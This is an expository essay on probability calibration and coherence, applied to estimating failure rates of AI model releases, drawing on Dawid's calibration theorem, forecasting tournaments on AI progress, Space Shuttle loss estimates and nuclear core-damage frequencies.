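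Suppose Judge A and Judge B both give each of 100 releases a 1% chance of failure, and then learn that eight failed. Judge A would have given eight or more failures a probability of about one in 120,000, compared with about one in 280 for Judge B. Judge B now raises her estimate for the next release to 4.5%. Judge A stays at 1%, because he treated the releases as independent, so no outcome could change his estimate for another release. He obviously should change it anyway, but by doing so he would admit that he never really regarded the releases as independent.

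### Why a regulator can't simply rescale the estimates

A regulator may know a company's record better than the company does. Suppose the company gave each of many releases a 1% chance of failure, and the regulator finds that 3% of them failed. An obvious remedy is to triple the company's future estimates. More generally, the regulator could plot a calibration curve, which shows how often releases failed at each probability the company stated, and replace each new estimate with the corresponding frequency.

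Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) proved in *A cautionary note on global recalibration* that this can't work as a general rule if the company's estimates are coherent. Suppose the company will choose one of its 100 models at random for an outside audit, and rightly gives each model a 1% chance of being chosen. If the regulator changes every "1%" to "3%", the corrected probabilities add up to 300%, even though only one model will be chosen.

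Their proof generalises the example. Suppose exactly one of n events must happen, and the judge gives each a probability of 1/n. A correction that depends only on the stated number must change every 1/n to the same value, and the corrected probabilities must add up to one, so each is still 1/n. The probability that one of a particular k of these events happens is the sum of their probabilities, so it is k/n both before and after the correction. The correction therefore leaves every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged, as long as the judge can divide the possibilities into any number of equally likely parts. She can do this if she has a smooth probability distribution for even one quantity.

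The proof allows corrections that depend on the event. Kadane and Fischhoff mention a weather forecaster who predicts rain too often. It may help to change his 80% for rain to 70%, and his 20% for no rain to 30%, but he can't change every 80% to 70% regardless of the event. Similarly, the regulator could triple only the company's estimates of serious failure, changing 1% to 3% and the matching 99% chance of safety to 97%, and leave the lottery probabilities unchanged. Even this rule can't apply to high estimates, since tripling 40% gives 120%.

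The company's numbers might also be incoherent. Kadane and Fischhoff note that researchers rarely check for coherence thoroughly, and that people often give numbers between 0 and 100% that don't behave like probabilities. A calibration curve might then be useful only under the conditions in which it was measured. In one common experiment, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how sure they are. They tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions, where they get about 60% right, and underconfident on easy ones, where they get about 80% right. One plausible explanation is that they expect to get about 70% right and don't adjust enough for difficulty. A correction based on hard questions would lower their confidence on easy questions, which was already too low.

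A regulator could make a similar mistake by building a curve from routine updates and applying it to a much more capable model. If the company's assessors are used to easy cases, they may be too cautious about routine updates and too confident about the new model. The correction would then lower a failure estimate that was already too low.

Three failures in 100 releases would not be very surprising even if the estimates were sound and added up to one. Judge A puts the probability of three or more failures at 8%, and Judge B puts it at 12.5%. If Judge B learned of the three failures, she would raise her estimate for the next release from 1% to 2%. Tripling it to match the observed rate would give her original opinion no weight.

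*Calibration and the Expert Problem* goes further and suggests that calibration can't be usefully defined without reference to the decision-maker. On this view, the regulator should ask how much she can learn from the company's 1%, given what she already knows, rather than what the figure means in general. She may learn a lot from it if she has seen nothing else, but little if she has already seen the company's test results.

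Rescaling also affects only the expected total. Tripling 100 estimates of 1% raises the expected number of failures from one to three, but a calibration curve doesn't show whether that means a few independent failures or a 3% chance that all 100 releases fail. The regulator needs to know the company's reasons for its estimates to tell these cases apart.

Kadane and Fischhoff think it is better to help judges give good estimates in the first place. They recommend prompt and unambiguous feedback, clear incentives to be candid about uncertainty, and checks that the judge's estimates are consistent with one another. A judge who never learns the outcomes can't get that feedback, but can still use the incentives and consistency checks.

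### Forecasting AI progress without feedback

Forecasts about AI provide a practical test of whether people's errors are independent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor cited this tournament for its widely differing estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

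The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, which were known by mid-2025. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

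| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than expected on all four questions. As in Dawid's example, but on a smaller scale, the true values all fell on the same side of the forecasters' medians. Four out of four is weak evidence by itself, since four coin tosses all come up heads one time in 16, but some of the results were far from the median.

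If we read each percentage as the chance of a result at least that good, and treat the four results as independent, the superforecasters' figures multiply to about one in 32,000. That exaggerates the surprise, because the thresholds are the results themselves, not values chosen in advance. A sound forecaster's percentages would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the product of four such numbers is often small. The chance of a product as small as the superforecasters' is about 0.8%, and the chance of one as small as the experts' is about 13%. So it is hard to believe both that the results were independent and that the superforecasters' estimates were sound. For the experts, the same combination is only doubtful.

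The calculation can't show which of the two assumptions was wrong. A superforecaster might have thought that one advance in language models would raise all the scores together. She could then have coherently given all four results a joint probability of up to 2.3%, the lowest of her four estimates. Or she might have been sure that progress would be slow, and been wrong. Either way, it would have been a mistake to add or multiply her estimates as if their errors would cancel out.

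The forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes captured a year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This suggests that the forecasters' errors came from how they thought about each subject, not from pessimism about technology in general. Some of these errors might cancel out for someone who forecasts many subjects, but a judge who assesses only AI models can't count on that.

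These questions were about what AI can do, and a forecaster could answer them wrongly but still be right about how often releases fail. The two kinds of error are connected if a model's danger depends on its abilities. A company that underestimates how quickly its models are learning to write attack software could set its failure estimates too low for several releases in a row.

An earlier set of contests had similar results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters in mid-2021 to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt's finding that the true results were in "the far right tail" of the predictions.

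By the second year of these contests, according to the same review, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Seeing the first year's results may have helped him, though the superforecasters had seen them too and still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also says that experts underpredicted progress by more than forecasters did, so these contests don't make clear which group a regulator should prefer.

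The institute's review doesn't identify a better group either. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were nearly equally accurate overall. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. Taking a median helps when people make different mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone judging AI releases would face the same difficulty. If 1% of models fail, a rule that calls every model safe will be right 99 times in 100, and its record will look excellent before any failures occur.

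The institute also couldn't use short-run accuracy to decide whose estimates of long-term risks to believe. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with those estimates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and the other half from disagreement between experts. A regulator who asks a single expert for a range would therefore miss about half of the variation. If "variation" here means variance, the standard deviation across the whole panel is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert.

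One panelist's answers can also depend on one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth round, which asked how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading AI companies. Some experts believe that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that capabilities explode, and the institute designed the questions to draw out forecasts about that mechanism. A panelist who is wrong about it could be wrong on many of the questions.

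In the eighth round, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute collected updates to an earlier forecast for the first time. It had originally asked panelists in the summer of 2025 to forecast AI's impact on human society by 2040. Nobody will know the outcome for years, so panelists who change their minds must rely on other evidence. The same round also asked about near-term progress in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Those questions could give panelists feedback much sooner.

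## A judge who learns each outcome: the weather forecaster

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained, and can use that when forecasting the next day. Dawid proved his calibration theorem for forecasters in this position. Suppose a judge of AI models also learns whether each model has failed, where a failure is a serious security breach, before she judges the next.

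### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the average forecast with the fraction of days on which it rained. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that the gap between the two will shrink to zero as the days go by. This requires only that he derive every forecast from one coherent set of opinions, updated with what he has learned so far. He doesn't have to regard the days as independent, or even as exchangeable.

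The same holds for any infinite subset of days, as long as someone can decide whether to include each day before knowing its weather. Otherwise, someone could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look wrong. Allowed subsets include the days that follow a rainy day and the days on which the forecaster gives a chance of about 30%. Because the second kind is allowed, he must expect to be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

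Checking calibration on subsets of releases can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the overall record. Suppose that 1% of all releases fail, but 20% of releases that immediately follow a failure also fail, because the company rushes out a patched version. A judge who always says 1% is calibrated over the whole series but greatly underestimates the risk of the patched versions. Dawid proposes this kind of check for forecasters who assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information.

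### Why the errors cancel out

Define the judge's error on a release as the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) minus her estimate. At an estimate of 1%, the error is 0.99 if the model fails and −0.01 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities it averages

0.01 × 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.

This is true whatever happened to the earlier releases, because she took them into account when she chose the 1%.

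The variance of the total error is the average of its square. Squaring the total error gives the square of each error plus the products of all the pairs. Every product averages zero because she knows the earlier error when she judges the later release, and the later error still averages zero given that knowledge. The variance of the total error is therefore the sum of the separate variances, as it would be for independent releases.

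Each error has variance p(1 − p), where p is the estimate, which is at most 1/4. After n releases, the total error therefore has a standard deviation of at most √n/2, and the average error has one of at most 1/(2√n). This limit on the average error is 5 percentage points after 100 releases and 0.5 points after 10,000. For estimates near 1%, the standard deviation of the average error is about 1 point after 100 releases and 0.1 points after 10,000.

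This shows that the gap is probably small at any one late date. To prove that it shrinks to zero and stays there, Dawid divides each error by the number of forecasts so far and adds up the results. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the variance of this weighted sum never exceeds π²/24. By a standard theorem about martingales (running totals whose next step always averages zero given the past), the weighted sum therefore converges, which it can do only if the average error goes to zero.

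Judge C, who thinks that either every release will fail or none will, shows how much feedback helps. If he never learned the outcomes, he could be certain that he wouldn't be calibrated. When he learns each outcome, he gives the first release a 1% chance of failure, then gives every later release 100% if the first one failed and 0% if it didn't. After 100 releases, his estimates add up to 99.01 if all of them failed and 0.01 if none did, so he is off by less than one failure either way.

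But he couldn't have said at the start what total to expect. The theorem compares the number of failures with the sum of the estimates as the judge revises them, and nobody knows that sum in advance. A company that wants to predict how many of its next 100 models will fail has to rely on today's estimates. For Judge B, who is unsure of the underlying rate, the standard deviation of the total is 1.40 around her original prediction of one failure and 0.99 around the sum of her revised estimates.

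### How Judge B gets from 1% to 0.5%

Judge B starts by treating the underlying failure rate as the smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1. Each release gets its own random number and fails if that number is below the rate. If 100 releases pass without a failure, all their numbers were above the rate, so Judge B now treats the rate as the smallest of 199 numbers. The next release fails only if its number is the smallest of all 200, which has a 0.5% chance.

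After n releases with r failures, her estimate is (1 + r)/(100 + n). A single failure in the first 100 releases would have left her estimate at 1%. Judge A, who regards the releases as independent, estimates 1% whatever the outcomes.

If the actual failure rate is 3%, her estimates start too low and catch up. On average, three of the first 100 releases fail, while her estimates for them add up to about 1.6. Over 1,000 releases, an average of 30 fail and her estimates add up to 25. By then she gives each new release about a 2.8% chance of failing. Dawid explains that the estimates will catch up whenever the forecaster's model is right and his starting opinion rules out no possible rate.

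Feedback also removes an excuse for a bad record. The forecaster who found 80% of the true figures above his medians could blame a hidden connection between the quantities. A forecaster who states a median temperature each day, after seeing all the earlier temperatures, can't do this, because each median already allows for any connection he believes in. According to his own beliefs, whether each temperature turns out above or below his median is like an independent toss of a fair coin.

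### A judge who can't doubt herself

Dawid thought his theorem was a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, and a sensible one wouldn't be sure that he is. Yet a coherent forecaster must give his own long-run miscalibration a probability of zero. This breaks "Cromwell's rule", the principle that nobody should give zero probability to something that could happen.

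The judge can't solve this problem by correcting her estimates. Suppose 3% of the releases she called "1%" have failed. She already knew that record when she called the next release "1%", so treating that estimate as 3% would give the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence.

Dawid came to these questions through meetings with physicians about how best to use medical tests, according to *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023). He advised treating your own opinions like a diagnostic computer program, which you use while it seems to work and change or discard when its predictions clash with the facts. He admitted that this was incoherent and that nothing guaranteed it would work better. *Coherence and calibration* (Draper, 2006) likewise holds that coherence and calibration should both guide Bayesian work.

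Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but was less troubled by it. To satisfy its assumptions, a forecaster would have to list everything he might ever learn, including scientific theories nobody has thought of yet, and decide in advance how each would change his forecasts. No one can do that, but Kadane didn't think it unreasonable for a forecaster who had done it to expect good calibration in the infinitely distant future. He also asked what finite record should persuade a forecaster that he is miscalibrated, and thought Dawid had been vague about this.

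*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) describes a way to test a forecaster by betting. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets at the forecaster's odds, never risking more than he has. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose the sceptic suspects that a judge's "1%" should be 3%. He starts with $1 and bets on each release so that his money triples if the model fails and shrinks by about 2% if it doesn't. After 100 releases with three failures he has $3.73, which is only weak evidence against her estimates. With five failures he has about $35, and the judge should start doubting them. The test works even if the releases aren't independent, because he bets on one release at a time, at odds that already reflect everything she has learned.

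### When the outcome depends on the estimate

Dawid left open whether any coherent set of opinions would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none would be.

Oakes imagines that nature knows the forecaster's method. Nature sets the actual chance of rain 50 percentage points above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and to 100% minus the forecast if it is above 50%. So it rains on 60% of the days with a 10% forecast, and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast. The forecast never equals the actual chance, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every number he uses.

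Vovk and colleagues describe an even simpler example from Dawid's reply, in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Neither example contradicts Dawid's theorem, because the coherent forecaster was wrongly certain that the weather wouldn't behave like this.

Unlike the weather, AI companies respond to forecasts. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of failure without added safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them, and the company adds them only if its judge puts the chance at 2% or more. The judge can't give a correct estimate, because any estimate below 2% is too low and any estimate of 2% or more is too high.

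She can still look calibrated to anyone who rounds her estimates to the nearest tenth of a percent. If she says 1.99% for three releases in every seven and 2% for the other four, the average chance of failure is (3 × 4% + 4 × 0.5%)/7 = 2%, which matches her rounded estimates. Vovk and colleagues find the same effect in Dawid's example, where their forecasting method settles close to 50% and no observer with limited precision can detect the error. The company would learn more by asking her for two estimates, one with the safeguards and one without.

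### Passing the test without knowing anything

In Oakes's argument, the chance of rain each day can depend on that day's forecast. A forecaster who chooses his forecasts partly at random can do much better if the chance of rain can't depend on the result of the random draw. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that such a forecaster can be practically sure of being calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does and however little he knows about it.

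A later review, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature. If nature had to announce its strategy first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to, say, the nearest percent, and be very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that in a finite game of this kind, a player who may randomise does just as well without hearing the opponent's strategy first. So some randomised forecasting method must do as well against every possible sequence of weather.

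More demanding tests don't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni that covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and that someone who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass. For every such test, some random method passes just as reliably with no knowledge of the subject. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, found a limit to a related result. Random methods can pass every well-behaved test only if they state their forecasts with ever greater precision. At any fixed precision, each method fails some test.

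A good calibration record therefore doesn't prove that a judge understands AI models or that she can predict a total, such as how many of the next 100 releases will fail. Foster and Vohra point out that calibration guarantees only that forecasts will eventually match the outcomes already seen.

A regulator can make ignorance harder to hide by comparing two judges. One test in the review checks whether each judge is calibrated within every group of cases that received the same forecast from the other. An ignorant judge can't be sure of passing if the other knows the true probabilities, but two ignorant judges may both be able to pass a comparative test.

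### Scores that reward knowing which release will fail

Always predicting the average is an even simpler way to be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that such predictions are perfectly calibrated but give no information about individual cases. A proper scoring rule can distinguish this predictor from a real expert. Under such a rule, a judge gets her best expected score by reporting what she actually thinks.

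The best-known example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimates and the outcomes, where lower is better. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits it into two parts. The calibration score measures how far each stated probability is from the frequency of failure among the releases that received it. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among releases that received the same probability. A judge who separates the dangerous models from the safe ones gets a low refinement score, even if she gives each group the wrong probability.

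The table shows how four judges would score on 100 releases of which exactly one failed.

| Estimates | Expected total | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every release | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for ten releases, including the one that failed; 0% for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| 100% for the one that failed; 0% for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
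| 0% for every release | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

The first three judges were equally well calibrated and predicted the total equally well, but they differed greatly in what they knew about individual models. The Brier score also removes the temptation that Seidenfeld described, to report 1% for every model and hide which ten are risky, because a judge who did that would expect a worse score (0.0099 instead of 0.0090).

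When failures are rare, though, the score barely penalizes a judge for ruling them out. The judge who did so scored 0.0100, almost the same as the judge who gave every release a 1% chance of failure. A logarithmic score would give the first judge an infinite penalty, because he assigned zero probability to something that happened.

Foster and Hart also show how to improve someone else's forecasts without losing the expertise in them, using a method they call "calibeating". It replaces each 70% forecast, for example, with the fraction of earlier 70% days on which it rained. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration score, whatever the weather. Dawid lacked this kind of guarantee when he recommended recalibration. The corrected forecasts may still be incoherent, so the method doesn't conflict with Kadane and Fischhoff's proof about rescaling.

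A regulator could apply this method to a company's estimates, but it would work badly initially, because it would replace every 1% estimate after the first with zero until a model with that estimate failed.

Regulators and companies also differ in how much they lose from each kind of mistake, so one score may not suit both. Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that forecasts calibrated in the usual sense are calibrated under every proper scoring rule with bounded losses. Calibeating doesn't always carry over to other proper rules, but the simple replacement method works for all rules under which a small change in the forecast has only a small effect on the loss. They also connect calibration to decisions. A regulator who acts on calibrated estimates as though they were true could not have done better in the long run by consistently reading "2%" as some other number.

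### Weather forecasters and pundits

Dawid cites a 1977 study by the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. By then American forecasters were routinely giving probabilities of rain. They had also tried giving probabilities for temperature ranges, such as a 75% chance that the day's high in Denver would be between 63 and 67°F.

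People who forecast politics and markets have done much worse. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Having to wait up to ten years for each answer may help explain the difference, though politics may also be harder to predict than tomorrow's rain.

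Weather forecasters also build up a useful record quickly. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days a year expects 300 rainy days out of 1,000 after ten years, with a standard deviation of 14.5. If the true chance is 25%, he will probably see about 250, and the mistake will be obvious. A judge who gives each of 100 AI models a 1% chance of failure expects one failure, with a standard deviation of about one, so she couldn't tell whether the true chance was 0.5% or 2%.

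### How many clean releases a claim needs

Suppose releases fail independently at one fixed rate. A run of 100 releases without a failure then rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%, because at a rate of 2.95% the chance of such a run is 0.9705¹⁰⁰, or 5%.

As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean releases. Supporting a claim of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean releases, ten times as many as a claim of 1%. At one release a month, that would take 250 years. If one release failed, the developer would need about 4,700 in all.

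Judge B reaches low numbers sooner because she starts with an opinion. After 100 clean releases, she is 95% sure that the rate is below 1.5%. A frequentist would need 199 clean releases to set the same limit, so her starting opinion counts for as much as 99 clean releases. After 900 clean releases, she would estimate a rate of 0.1% but still see a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. A regulator who doesn't share her starting opinion has no reason to accept either figure.

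Dawid's theorem can't fill this gap, because it shows only that the difference between the estimates and the frequency will shrink in percentage points, and for rare failures the ratio matters more. A judge who estimates 0.1% when the actual rate is 1% is off by only 0.9 percentage points, but she underestimates the expected total by a factor of ten. At a 1% rate, there is a 37% chance that 100 releases would pass without a failure to reveal her error.

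The bounds also depend on the failure rate staying the same. If each new model is more capable than the last, 100 clean releases of weaker models may be weak evidence about the next one. The theorem allows the rate to change, but the judge then has to estimate the changes correctly, and we can't tell from a clean record whether she has.

### Outcomes that come late, stay hidden or cause disputes

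The long-run guarantee still holds when each outcome arrives after a fixed delay. Suppose a company releases a model every month and needs a year to find out whether each one has failed. The judge knows how last January's model turned out before she judges this January's, so the theorem applies to the series of January releases. The same reasoning applies to every other month's series.

But the errors within a year may no longer cancel out. If each year's twelve models share their flaws, and so fail or succeed together, she learns about a flaw only after releasing all twelve. Ten years of monthly releases then test her judgement only ten separate times. If she gives each model a 1% chance of failure, the standard deviation of her total error over those ten years rises from 1.1 failures to 3.8.

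Vovk and Shafer asked Dawid how much his wider approach depends on forecasting one step at a time. He answered that forecasting a week ahead every day spoils many of the approach's results, because they then depend on which statistical model you assume. He called this an important problem and said he didn't know what to do with it.

Hidden failures are a bigger problem, because the theorem applies only to events the judge eventually learns about. Suppose half of all breaches stay secret. A judge who treats "no report" as "no failure" can become perfectly calibrated about reports while estimating only half the true chance of failure. A hundred releases without a report would then rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 6,000 such releases. She can't work out from the reports what share of breaches stays secret, since a 1% failure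 rate with half of failures reported produces as many reports, on average, as a 0.5% rate with all of them reported. She needs other evidence, such as whether the company's monitoring detects planted breaches.

Disputes over what counts as a failure are dangerous if the company settles them after the fact. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are involved in serious breaches, and the company decides that seven of these were the users' fault and don't count. Its recorded failure rate falls from 1% to 0.3%, and an estimate of 0.3% looks well calibrated. This has the same effect as choosing which days to count after seeing the weather, and Dawid's theorem doesn't apply to days chosen that way. To prevent this, the company has to define a failure before each release and let someone else decide whether one has happened.

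## Space Shuttle flights and nuclear reactors: estimates set against counted accidents

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times, and its managers and engineers had estimated the risk long before the program ended. In this comparison, each flight corresponds to a model release, and a failure is the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Nobody can hide such a loss or deny that it was a failure.

### The Shuttle: 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100

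The Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

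The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. The Shuttle's two boosters were rockets of this type. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. These rates are for a single rocket, so having two boosters would double the risk for each Shuttle flight.

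NASA officials rejected this reference class because those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote in 1985, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials said they relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but their own engineers judged failure to be a thousand times more likely than they did.

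Estimates of the main engines' chance of failure varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, NASA's managers 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the known faults that NASA hadn't fixed.

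He also found that NASA had changed its definition of engine failure. Under US aviation rules, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

### Two losses in 135 flights

The Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 on its way back to Earth. The New York Times (2005) reported two losses in 113 flights up to that point, and NASA then flew 22 more missions without a loss.

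Over 135 flights, the expected number of losses is 0.00135 under the managers' estimate and 1.35 under the engineers'. If the flights were independent, the chance of two or more losses was about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39% under the engineers'.

The managers can't defend their figure by saying that the flights were not independent. However the flights depend on one another, the chance of two or more losses is at most half the expected number of losses. Their figure therefore puts that chance at no more than 0.0675%, or about 1 in 1,500.

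Even if nobody would have kept the estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight after Challenger, it allowed at most a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss in the first 25 flights. A more serious objection is that Feynman examined the estimate only because a Shuttle had broken up. If we look only at programmes that have had accidents, we will sometimes find one that was merely unlucky. The loss of Columbia avoids this problem because it came after people had started watching. Under the same estimate, the chance of another loss in the 110 flights after Challenger was at most about 1 in 900.

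The engineers' figure fits the total, but so do many others. At the usual 95% level, two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. We also can't tell from the total whether the risk was constant.

### NASA's reconstruction of the risk

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate what the risk had been at important points in the programme. It gave 1 in 12 for the first flight. An earlier news report of NASA's results, quoted by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

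The figures in the news report add up to 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. If the flights were independent, the chance of at most one loss was about 25%, so NASA was somewhat lucky. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits the final total of losses well, but by these figures the risk was ten times higher when they made it. The 24 successful flights before Challenger couldn't have shown that the estimate was too low, because at 95% confidence they rule out only risks above about 12% per flight.

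NASA's managers treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and he compared relying on earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

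Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps rather than falling steadily with experience. It hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't addressed its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) describes the main steps. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Later, to comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle during launch, and the risk rose by about 80%. After a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia, further changes cut the risk by about 35%. Hamlin calculated that the risk was almost ten times lower at the end of the programme than at the start.

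NASA flew 87 missions without a loss between the two accidents, and the Freon change came partway through that run. A judge who treated the flights as exchangeable would have lowered her estimate of the risk after each success, even as the actual risk rose.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful analyst could have known at the time by removing from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They found that the actual risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would then have shown. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. Formal predictions had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.

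The reconstruction's model already includes the lessons of both accidents, so it isn't an independent check on the record. The reconstruction may also have missed faults that never caused an accident.

### Core-damage frequency

For nuclear reactors, the failure is core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines this as fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material it releases could significantly affect public health if it escaped. Core-damage frequency is the average number of such events per reactor-year. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, and it corresponds to the release of one AI model.

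No plant runs long enough for anyone to measure a frequency of 1 in 20,000 directly, so engineers calculate it with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list events that could start an accident, such as an earthquake or a power cut, and work out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors would then damage the core. They estimate the frequency of each combination, largely from records of individual components, and add up the results. The NRC considers pumps and similar components roughly exchangeable, so counting their failures is reasonable.

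Assessments of 61 US reactors gave core-damage frequencies from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000. The NRC adds up these figures across the country's reactors, as we did with the estimates for releases, and gets an expected 0.005 core-damage accidents a year. If nothing changes, there is about a 5% chance of at least one over ten years.

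Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such estimates with the worldwide accident record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years, and he counted eight that had suffered a significant fuel meltdown: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), one each at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

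At 1 accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected total for all those reactor-years is 0.76 accidents. If accidents were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 700,000.

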